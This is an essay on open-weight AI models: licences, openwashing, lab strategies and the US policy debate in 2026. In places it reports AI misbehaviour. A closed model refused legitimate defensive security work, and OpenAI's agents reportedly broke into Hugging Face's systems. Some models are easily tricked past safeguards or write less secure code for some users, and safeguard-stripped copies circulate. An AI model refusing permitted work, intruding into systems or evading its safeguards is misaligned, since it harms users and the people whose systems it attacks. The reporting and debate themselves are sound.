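Without its training code, gpt-oss meets neither the OSI's definition nor the requirements for Class II. It would probably qualify for Class III if OpenAI's documentation is complete enough. According to Smith and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1, which also came with public weights and private training data, received a Class III classification in January 2025.

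The OSI's volunteers tested an early version of Olmo. Their conclusion should also apply to the more recent Olmo 3 if Ai2 released the same components with it.

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption treats gpt-oss and Ai2's model the same way, even though Ai2 disclosed much more. gpt-oss has a suitable licence and public weights, and OpenAI doesn't charge for it, so it qualifies unless it poses systemic risk. The exemption therefore gives OpenAI no reason to publish the model's training code or data.

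The OSI's definition dates from 2024, so it can't establish what OpenAI promised in 2015. Still, gpt-oss comes closer to Altman's promise that everyone could use OpenAI's work than to his promise that it would be open source. It fails the OSI's test, and so do the two open-weight models from Musk's company, xAI.

### How users judge openness

Lee and colleagues studied what "open" means to people who use open-weight models by analyzing r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running AI models on one's own hardware. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted the posts by topic with software, and closely read some of the most discussed threads. The paper gives the number of threads they read as 134 in one place and 124 in another.

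Some members called a model open source only if they could rebuild it, which takes the weights, the code and the data. Others thought the code for running the model was enough. They compared weights to the icons that come with a program, since software licences have never required developers to open every icon. By that logic, a company could call a model open source while keeping its weights secret, though nobody else could use the model without them.

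A more pragmatic group cared about what they could do with a model. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone can afford to retrain it, and valued the weights far more. Others said the commercial limits in many licences would never affect an individual or even a typical business. They wanted to keep private data on their own machines and use models that didn't change without warning. One member used AI in therapy and had to run it locally to protect patients' privacy.

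gpt-oss came out after the period studied, but it offers what these users wanted. They can run it offline under a permissive licence, and OpenAI can't change their copy.

The study is good evidence of how enthusiasts think, but much weaker evidence of what the public understands by "open". People join the forum because they want to run models, so they value weights. Someone who audits training data for private information would have different priorities. A single researcher also coded all the discussions, though the team reviewed the interpretations together.

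### When "open" becomes openwashing

Openwashing means calling a model open while withholding what people normally expect an open model to include. White and colleagues attribute some of the mislabelling to developers who don't understand that open-source licences were written for code. Smith and colleagues describe companies using the label more deliberately, to influence policymakers, regulators and customers.

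Lee and colleagues want critics to use the charge more precisely. Members of r/LocalLLaMA knew which parts were missing from the models they used, argued about it openly, and often decided that the weights were worth having anyway. Nobody had deceived them. A partial release can be useful, and withholding training data isn't dishonest if the developer discloses it.

The charge is stronger when the audience can't easily check the claim. A reader of a news story may take "open source" to mean that outsiders can inspect everything, and a company may build on a model before its lawyers find a restriction in the licence. The claim could also mislead a regulator into granting an exemption that the developer doesn't deserve.

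By that standard, Musk's description of Grok 2.5 as open source is a good example of openwashing, because he was addressing the general public about a model with a revocable licence. The case against OpenAI is weaker, because gpt-oss has a permissive licence. But "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open source software, so the name suggests more than OpenAI released.

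## What labs release when they call a model open

By late 2026, several labs were describing their models more carefully than Musk had when he called Grok 2.5 open source. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Beijing lab Moonshot AI all call their largest downloadable models "open-weight", as in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The label is accurate, but it covers licences with very different terms, and readers can't tell from it whether a lab has kept a stronger model for itself.

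The table compares ten labs that release open models, or plan to, with Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private. If a lab releases many models, the table lists the series.

| Lab | Latest open release | Licence | What the lab withholds | Is its best model open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Meta's own; large hosts need a separate deal | Training data | Probably not; Meta lists a newer Muse Spark 1.3 |
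| Google (US) | Gemma series | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4; Google's own terms before that | Training data | No; Gemini 4 Argon is closed |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Mistral's own; hosts need a separate deal | Training data; a specialised cybersecurity version | Yes, apart from the cybersecurity version |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash, September 2026, updated in October | MIT | Training data | Yes, at its release |
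| Alibaba (China) | Qwen series | Apache 2.0 for the open Qwen3 models | Training data; weights of Qwen3-Max | Not in the Qwen3 generation |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Moonshot's own; large hosts need a separate deal | Training data | Yes, with weakened cybersecurity skills |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | MIT for earlier MiMo models | Training data | Apparently yes |
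| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron series | Mostly Nvidia's own open-model licences | Part of the training data | Apparently yes |
| Reflection AI (US) | Open-weight models, under a plan from 2025 | – | Most training data and methods, under the plan | That was the plan |
| Ai2 (US) | Olmo series | Apache 2.0 | No major component | Yes |
| Anthropic (US) | No Claude model | – | Weights, training code and data | No |

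(MIT, like Apache 2.0, is a standard permissive licence.)

The startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. Anthropic gives away some software, such as the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other programs. But news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* groups Anthropic with OpenAI as companies that offer their strongest models only through their own services.

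### What stays private

Nearly every lab in the table withholds its training data, and a lab that has to describe its data can do so vaguely. In its EU summary of Muse Spark's training data, Meta (2026) listed public posts from Instagram and Facebook, material licensed from rights holders, and "a range of publicly available datasets". A reader can't tell from this list whether the data included a particular novel or test. Nvidia falls between Meta and Ai2, since it has published much but not all of Nemotron's training data.

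A lab can also release a model's weights before publishing all of its safety evidence. When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, it published test results in the model card (the document that accompanies a model) and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

Some labs hold back dangerous skills rather than parts of the model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to attackers. Moonshot's own figures, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, suggest a fairly small reduction: the released model solves 81% of the problems in a hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Mistral gives selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised version of Large 4 that the public can't download, according to news.at's *Mistral Large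 4*. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Cyber, but keeps the general model closed too.

### Whom the licences stop

The best-known restriction on an open-weight model is in the licences for Llama, the series Meta released from 2023 to 2025. Under the Llama 2 licence of July 2023, a company needed Meta's permission if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users. Meta could refuse for any reason.

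Very few companies have more than 700 million users. The clause required Google, Apple and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to ask Meta, a competitor, before building Llama into their products. It had no effect on universities, hospitals and almost all startups. Meta counted users only in the month before the model came out, so a small company that later grew past the limit could keep using that version.

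Another clause in the licences for Llama 2 and the original Llama 3 affected many more people by prohibiting the use of the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. It barred rival labs from distilling Llama, but it would also have barred a graduate student from generating practice questions with Llama and using them to train a small model of a different design. The student could have fine-tuned Llama itself on the same questions, because the clause exempted models derived from Llama.

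Meta would have struggled to enforce the ban. Outputs are ordinary text, and once someone posts them online, another developer can collect them without accepting Meta's licence. With Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta began to allow training on outputs if the new model's name started with "Llama". xAI still had a similar ban in its Grok 2 licence more than a year later.

DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone train on the outputs, sell the model or host it. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) gives Nvidia's Nemotron as an example of models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

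The newest restrictions are on hosting, meaning running a model on one's own servers and selling access to it. Their terms differ:

- **Muse Spark Open:** a company that, with its affiliates, took in more than $20 million over the past 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model or its outputs through API. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that developers may distil smaller models from it.
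- **Kimi K3.1 Pro:** a company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs an agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the model's name.
- **Mistral Large 4:** anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a commercial licence. news.at mentions no revenue threshold, so this looks like the strictest of the three.

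A bank could run any of these three models for its own staff without a hosting agreement. To rent them to customers, Amazon would need an agreement for each model, while a small hosting startup would need one only for Mistral's.

Hosting clauses matter more as open models get bigger, because fewer people can run the models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which have up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will therefore use these models through a host, and the developer can decide which large hosts may offer them.

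These clauses may also disqualify the three labs from the EU's open-source exemption, which doesn't cover models that need a separate commercial licence for particular uses. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such requirement.

### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Meta's hosting clause differs greatly from the position of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, two years earlier. In February 2023, Meta had offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked online within days. Meta let businesses use Llama 2 that July and released Llama 3 in April 2024.

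In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, which started behind the closed versions of Unix and overtook them as outsiders improved it. He argued that developers wanted to train models on their own data, keep that data private and avoid depending on a supplier that could change its prices or rules.

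Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama served Meta's interests. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also argued that Meta could afford to give Llama away because, unlike OpenAI, it didn't make its money by selling access to models.

In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta might stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing them would be irresponsible. He called the policy open source throughout, although the Llama licences do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

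Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Some also objected that Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular chatbot ranking instead of the one it had released. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its AI work. The next month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

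On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, and kept it closed. People could use it in Meta's apps, but only selected partners could reach it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the closed models that Meta's rivals sold to any paying customer. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as a clean break with Llama. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open source models.

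Meta then launched the Meta Model API alongside Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the API as the company's first paid access to its models, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. One of the main premises of Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer held, because Meta could now lose revenue by giving its models away.

In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is looser than any Llama licence. Outsiders were already adapting the model, as in *Optime 30B*, a modified version by arpecious whose page includes a copy of Muse Glimmer's model card. Meta gives privacy as a reason for opening a model like this. An assistant that manages someone's schedule and drafts their replies needs access to a lot of private information, which is safer if the model runs on the person's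 own computer.

Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models", but it was probably not releasing its best one. The name of the announcement's image file includes "muse-spark-1-2", which suggests that the open model is version 1.2, and Meta's developer site also lists a version 1.3.

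Meta returned to open weights six months after closing Muse Spark. This kept Zuckerberg's April promise, in his loose sense of "open source". But the licence on its strongest open model protects Meta's new API business, and the model with the free licence is much smaller.

### Which labs open their best models

American labs are often said to open small or old models and keep their best closed, while Chinese labs open their strongest. The table supports most of this. Google's Gemma models are much smaller than its flagships, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is comparable to the company's lighter models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and apparently Xiaomi have all released the weights of their best models.

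In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that its new open model, V4.1-Flash, had outperformed its larger flagship, V4-Pro. It said it would retire V4-Pro and send requests for that model to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready.

Alibaba is an exception among the Chinese companies. It has released dozens of Qwen models but withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest of its generation. Ai2 and Nvidia are exceptions among the American ones because they open their best language models, though neither has a closed frontier model to protect. Muse Spark Open also doesn't fit the account well, because it is a large model that Meta released within months of the closed original.

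Mistral has opened its largest model too. On October 6 it offered a preview of Large 4 through its API and promised the weights by the end of the month. Three days later, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that Mistral had used the word "open-weight" six times in its announcement while its documentation still listed the weights and the licence as "coming soon". Mistral released the weights on October 29, as promised. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral had trained the model for three more weeks, so the released version was better than the preview.

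Mistral released Large 4's weights as promised, but under a licence that restricts hosting. It had released the model's predecessor under Apache 2.0, so customers who expected the same licence got fewer rights.

Moonshot also sells access to a model shortly before it gives the weights away. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on October 23 and released the weights 12 days later, on November 4, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day. Mistral's delay was 23 days, and Grok 2 was a year old when xAI opened it.

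It is harder to say how close the open models are to the best closed ones. Moonshot reports that its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether an AI agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. By Moonshot's figures, that is nearly level with Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, at 66.4%, and ahead of OpenAI's first GPT-6 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at 58.2%.

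But nobody outside Moonshot had checked the result when the company announced it. Mistral cites a run of the same test, Terminal-Bench, by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, in which the earlier Kimi K3 scored 21%, against 41% for Mistral Large 4 and 6% for Muse Spark Open. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and it improved only from about 56% to 61% on Moonshot's own coding test. Much of the rise from 21% to 66% on Terminal-Bench therefore probably comes from differences in how Artificial Analysis and Moonshot ran the test.

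Whether a lab leads or trails its rivals explains the table about as well as its nationality does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the most to lose from giving away a leading model. Mistral is French and opens its largest model, but it trails the leaders, as most of the Chinese labs do. When Meta opened Muse Spark, three Chinese models beat it on a coding test, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

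Governments could also change the pattern. Brand and Lambert report that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. This would leave open releases alone for now, but officials could later use the approval procedure to stop them. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security restricted federal civilian agencies' purchases of DeepSeek's models.

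### Why companies open and close models

Companies have stated some of their commercial reasons publicly, and outsiders have inferred others from what the companies sell.

Recruiting is among the best documented reasons for labs to be open. In a 2016 email, Sutskever called openness the right strategy for recruitment, at least for a while. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open source was popular with researchers and helped Meta hire the best ones. Researchers who publish their work can build a reputation outside the company, which makes the job more attractive even at the same salary.

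Mistral markets Large 4 as a foundation for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a government or company can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. In a testimonial that Mistral published, the consulting firm Booz Allen praised the option to keep data within a client's own systems. Unlike a lab that sells only API access, Mistral can let such customers download the weights for free and still charge them for custom versions and support.

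Open weights can also make up for a shortage of computing power. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it couldn't keep up with demand, but still planned to publish the weights by July 27. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that this made practical sense because other companies could run K3 on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could alone. This is an inference, since Moonshot didn't comment, but the hosting clause for K3.1 Pro fits it well because it lets Moonshot earn money from the largest of those companies.

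Documents partly support the idea that labs open models to win developers when they are behind. In his letter, Zuckerberg described how outside developers would improve Llama and the tools around it. Commentators have inferred Meta's motive for releasing Muse Spark Open. The Indian Express calls the release an attempt to regain lost ground, and in Financial Express's view, Meta wants to attract developers while stopping cloud companies from profiting from its research.

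Selling chips and cloud services is a strong motive for releasing free models, though mostly an inferred one. Nvidia sells the chips that run most AI models, so every capable free model gives someone a reason to buy more of them, and Nvidia can earn back what it spends on Nemotron through hardware sales. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can rent computers to people who use Qwen, so neither company needs to make a profit on the model itself.

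Protecting revenue is the clearest reason for closing a model. OpenAI gave it as its first reason for keeping GPT-3 closed. Meta hasn't said it closed Muse Spark for this reason, but it started charging for API access soon afterwards, and its hosting clause protects that income.

DeepSeek shows that a lab can sell access without such protection, at least if it can keep its costs low. A model stores intermediate results during a long task so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much fast chip memory for these results as the previous generation did, and the company has cut its API prices. Lower costs are only a limited defence, because anyone who hosts the model gets the same savings.

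If labs open models only because they are behind, they should stop once they catch up. OpenAI did become more closed as it took the lead. Moonshot now claims to have nearly caught up with the best closed models, but it released its weights anyway. It gave up less than DeepSeek did, though, because its largest hosting competitors still have to negotiate with it.

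## The case for open frontier models

Many companies that profit from open-weight models argue that everyone else benefits from them too. Twenty-five companies and organisations made that case to American policymakers in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026). Some of their arguments go back to OpenAI's founding, and others come from the open source software movement. The signatories' commercial interests are a reason to check these arguments carefully, but don't make the arguments wrong.

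### Many AIs to check a bad one

OpenAI's founders thought that no single company should control the most capable AI. Their argument has three premises:

- Advanced AI will give whoever controls it great power over everyone else.
- A single owner could misuse that power or lose control of the AI, and nobody else would be strong enough to respond.
- If many people have AI of similar strength, the well-meaning majority can contain the rest.

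When Steven Levy interviewed Altman and Musk in December 2015, he asked whether open technology would also help a villain. Altman answered that humanity keeps its villains in check because most people are good, and he expected many AIs to stop a bad one in the same way. He was more worried about one AI far stronger than all the others, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Musk argued that if everybody had AI, no person or small group could use it to dominate others.

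Having more defenders than attackers is enough only if defending is about as easy as attacking. Suppose a million people have a powerful model and ten of them want to cause a disaster. If the ten plan to spread a computer virus, the other 999,990 can use the same model to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. If they plan to spread an engineered disease, being outnumbered matters much less, because defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people, and AI speeds up only some of those steps.

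Copies of an open-weight model also share the same weaknesses, unlike the crowd of separate people Altman had in mind, so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Access to the same weights doesn't give everyone equal power either, because a company with a thousand times as many chips as a university can run about a thousand times as many copies.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, returned to the founders' theme in a statement in early December 2026. He wanted the freedom to build with AI to be "not limited to a handful of companies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. But open weights would not loosen Nvidia's own hold on the AI chip market.

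Supporters of open weights can reply that limited computing power holds back lone attackers as well. They can add that someone could steal a closed model, or its owner could misuse it, and the public would have nothing comparable to respond with. These arguments are most convincing for cybersecurity, where defenders can fix their own systems before anyone attacks.

Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, but the model's safeguards failed to identify the work as defensive. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", Hugging Face's head of machine learning said in an interview quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight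 models*. This is one case, reported by a company whose business depends on open models. Anthropic could perhaps have prevented the problem by loosening the restrictions for vetted defenders. But Hugging Face needed help at once, and it could use GLM 5.2 without asking anyone's permission.

### What researchers can do with weights

The argument for outside research is that a developer has reasons to present its model favourably, so other people should test the model too, and they can test it more thoroughly if they have a copy. The letter's signatories warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

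A researcher who uses an API can only send text in and get text back. With the weights, the same researcher can also:

- record the numbers inside the model while it works on an answer
- change some of the weights and see how the model's behaviour changes
- repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version
- run tests that the developer's terms or filters would block

Suppose a model gives worse medical advice to patients who write in poor English. A researcher with API access can measure how much worse the advice is. A researcher with the weights can also look for the part of the model's computation where the poor English starts to affect the advice, change that part, and check whether the advice improves.

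Closed labs can answer that they give selected researchers access, as OpenAI said it did for GPT-4. A lab could also let a trusted institute examine the weights on the lab's own computers, which would avoid the risks of a public release. But the lab would still choose who studied its model, and it could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

If the strongest models stay closed, outsiders will mostly study weaker ones, and what they learn may not apply to the models that matter most. That is a good reason to want frontier models in particular to be open. Even with open weights, researchers would still need the training data for some checks.

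### The comparison with open source software

The signatories argue that open source software has shown "that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". In software, the process works like this:

1. Someone reads the code and finds a mistake, such as a missing password check.
2. They write a correction, called a patch, which may be only a few lines long.
3. The people who maintain the program review the patch and publish a new version.
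4. Users install the new version, which removes the mistake from their computers.

Nobody can spot a model's flaws by reading through its weights. No line among the billions of numbers shows that the model will help someone build a bomb. Researchers can search for patterns inside the model, but they find many flaws by trying different prompts, which they can often do through an API. To correct a flaw, the developer usually has to train the model further, which changes many weights at once and can cause new problems elsewhere.

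The developer can then publish better weights, but it can't update the copies people already have. Ordinary software has this problem too, since some users never install patches. But a company with a security hole in its web server wants the patch because the hole puts the company at risk. A criminal who uses a model to write phishing emails isn't harmed by the model's flaw, so he has no reason to install a version that refuses. He can keep the old copy or remove the safeguards from the new one. Tom's Hardware notes that anyone can download a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face with its safeguards already removed.

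The comparison works better for flaws that harm the user. If a model writes insecure code, the companies that rely on it want that fixed, and with open weights they can fine-tune the model themselves instead of waiting for the developer. Open weights could therefore make models more reliable for honest users without protecting anyone from people who misuse them. The signatories partly concede this, writing that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

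### Privacy, price and independence

The most practical argument for open weights is that they give customers more control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its work. And it can keep using the model if the developer withdraws it or changes its terms, as Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*.

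In 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 and planned to cut off the coding tool Cursor, though it has since dropped that plan. Both decisions gave customers of closed models reason to worry about losing access. A customer with downloaded weights would not have depended on either one.

The price argument for open models is that hosts compete to offer them. Any company with enough servers can offer a model whose weights are public, unless the licence forbids it. If one host charges twice its costs, another can offer the same model for less. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer of a closed model also has competitors, but they cannot sell the same model without its consent.

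*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report published that November, for which Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, explained how they choose models. Airbnb said closed models gave it "limited flexibility", compared with "full flexibility" from open-weight ones. The report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. Openness may explain only part of that gap, since the Manhattan Institute attributes some of China's success to state subsidies. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also cited lower costs when it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

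These benefits shrink for the largest models, because customers who rent one from a host must trust that host with their data, and hosting clauses like Meta's could keep prices up. But a customer who can switch hosts, or as a last resort buy the hardware, has more bargaining power than one with a single supplier.

Paying for training is a harder problem. If hosts compete until the price barely covers their computing costs, the developer earns little from the model it paid to train. Some developers can make up the loss by selling something else, such as chips, but a lab that depends on API sales can't.

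The Manhattan Institute has proposed a bargain for those labs, which have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had judged the risks. Customers could then plan for the next release, and a lab could charge for a new model before opening a version of it. The institute admits that few models would be strong enough to compete with China's, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property.

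### The argument about China

Many American supporters of open weights warn that if American labs stay closed, the world will build on Chinese models instead. They assume that businesses want open weights enough to take them from whoever offers them, and that relying on Chinese models would do harm.

There is good evidence that businesses will use Chinese models. According to the congressional report that Uren describes, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter passes requests to many models, so its customers are people who compare them, and the figure may overstate how common open-weight models are elsewhere. The figure also excludes companies that run a model on their own machines. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Musk's SpaceX acquired a model of Chinese origin when it bought the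 company.

The harm is less clear. A company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on American servers sends no data to Alibaba, and Alibaba can't switch the model off. Supporters of open weights advertise these benefits, so they can't simply treat every American user of Qwen as dependent on China. Uren found the congressional report vague about specific risks. It reassured him that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted. He thought the bigger danger was that cheaper Chinese models would beat American ones in the market.

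The Manhattan Institute is concerned that Chinese developers have to follow Beijing's content rules, which can shape a model's answers wherever it runs. It also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and in which several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. The Chinese government could stop labs from releasing new models, so a company that uses Qwen could keep its copy but might not get a better one.

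American labs could respond without opening their best models. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 labs each in America and China releasing high-quality models in November 2025, but found that many of the American ones released smaller models under stricter licences. Larger models with looser licences might win back many customers even if they were slightly behind the frontier. Opening the frontier models would also give Chinese labs the weights for free, which could work against a policy meant to keep America ahead.

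American companies also can't count on the word "open" to win over other countries. China's president, Xi Jinping, was using much the same language about openness when the letter came out (Fortune, 2026).

### The July 2026 letter

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter. The signatories wrote it amid growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models, partly to slow the spread of Chinese ones, according to Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. The letter itself doesn't mention China by name. Its signatories ask policymakers to:

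- give startups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models"
- treat distillation as a legitimate technique, and use targeted measures against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models

They don't ask any lab to open its best model. In their argument about cost, they even assume that customers will use smaller models for most jobs, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". Huang went further when he shared the letter on X, writing that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*).

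OpenAI and Google signed the letter late, so reports differ on whether they signed at all, while Anthropic declined. The original 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and Y Combinator, the firm Altman ran when he co-founded OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, correctly reported on July 24 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Three days later, Raymond (2026), in *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*, reported that OpenAI and Google had signed. The letter's own page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists both, along with Amazon and SpaceX, among more than 270 signatories as of August 3.

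Altman and Musk, who had just fought a trial partly about openness, both welcomed the letter. Musk wrote that it had his "full support". Altman said he was "glad to see this" and wanted America to win with both open-weight and proprietary models. The letter places no obligations on its signatories, so neither man had to change anything at his own company.

On July 27, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members agreed to develop and share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. SpaceX joined, but OpenAI and Google did not, according to Shivam.

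### How far Washington agrees

The Trump administration has largely accepted the argument against restricting American open models. Over the summer it told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through the government's voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. This fits poorly with the letter's call for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", because the government will find it harder to demonstrate harms in models it doesn't test.

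*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. But on November 24 a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models. The day before, Nvidia had announced that it would reinstate Huang as chief executive after a scandal. Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had pressed for his return, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter.

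That support doesn't extend to Chinese models. The administration has discussed making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI, though in mid-November it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Republican chairs of two House committees want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also want the government to give American developers of open-weight models more computing power, much as the letter's signatories had asked.

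The bill in Congress closest to the letter is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced by Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. According to his office's summary, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with the companies that make them, and develop policies to help them compete. It would also assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", including censorship, data theft and help with biological or nuclear weapons, and publish its findings. The summary includes no requirement for labs to release models.

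In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards, because the government would promote American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but it has a point about misuse. Criminals can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones, yet Evans's summary mentions no similar risk assessment for American models.

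Evans's bill is still far from becoming law. He introduced it as H.R. 10152 on August 27, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it on September 1. There is no sign that the full Energy and Commerce Committee has voted on it since. Lawmakers have talked about a December vote on a package of AI bills, but the eleven described in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) cleared a different committee in July, before Evans introduced his. If his bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse. He would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, according to the election results in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

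## The case for closed or conditional release

On December 17, 2015, six days after OpenAI launched, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued against open AI in an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* Sutskever accepted much of his argument in the January 2016 email to Musk, which said the lab should become less open over time. Critics of open releases now rely less on Alexander's predictions and more on what happens once anyone can download a model.

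### Alexander's three premises

Alexander began with a parable set in the 1920s. Some rich and powerful people fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world, so they look for a bomb that anyone can build. They find one that needs only parts from a Model T engine, though a small mistake in building it will destroy half the planet. They send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

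Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were worried about the wrong danger. Altman and Musk discussed a villain who uses a powerful AI, but Alexander doubted that anybody could control one. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a big enough lead to spend time on safety. If he publishes his discoveries, he loses that lead. Alexander argued that openness therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

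Sutskever's email, which Willison (2024) quoted the day after OpenAI published it, reduces the argument to one sentence with three premises:

- AI will leap from weak to superhuman very quickly, in what Alexander called a "hard takeoff".
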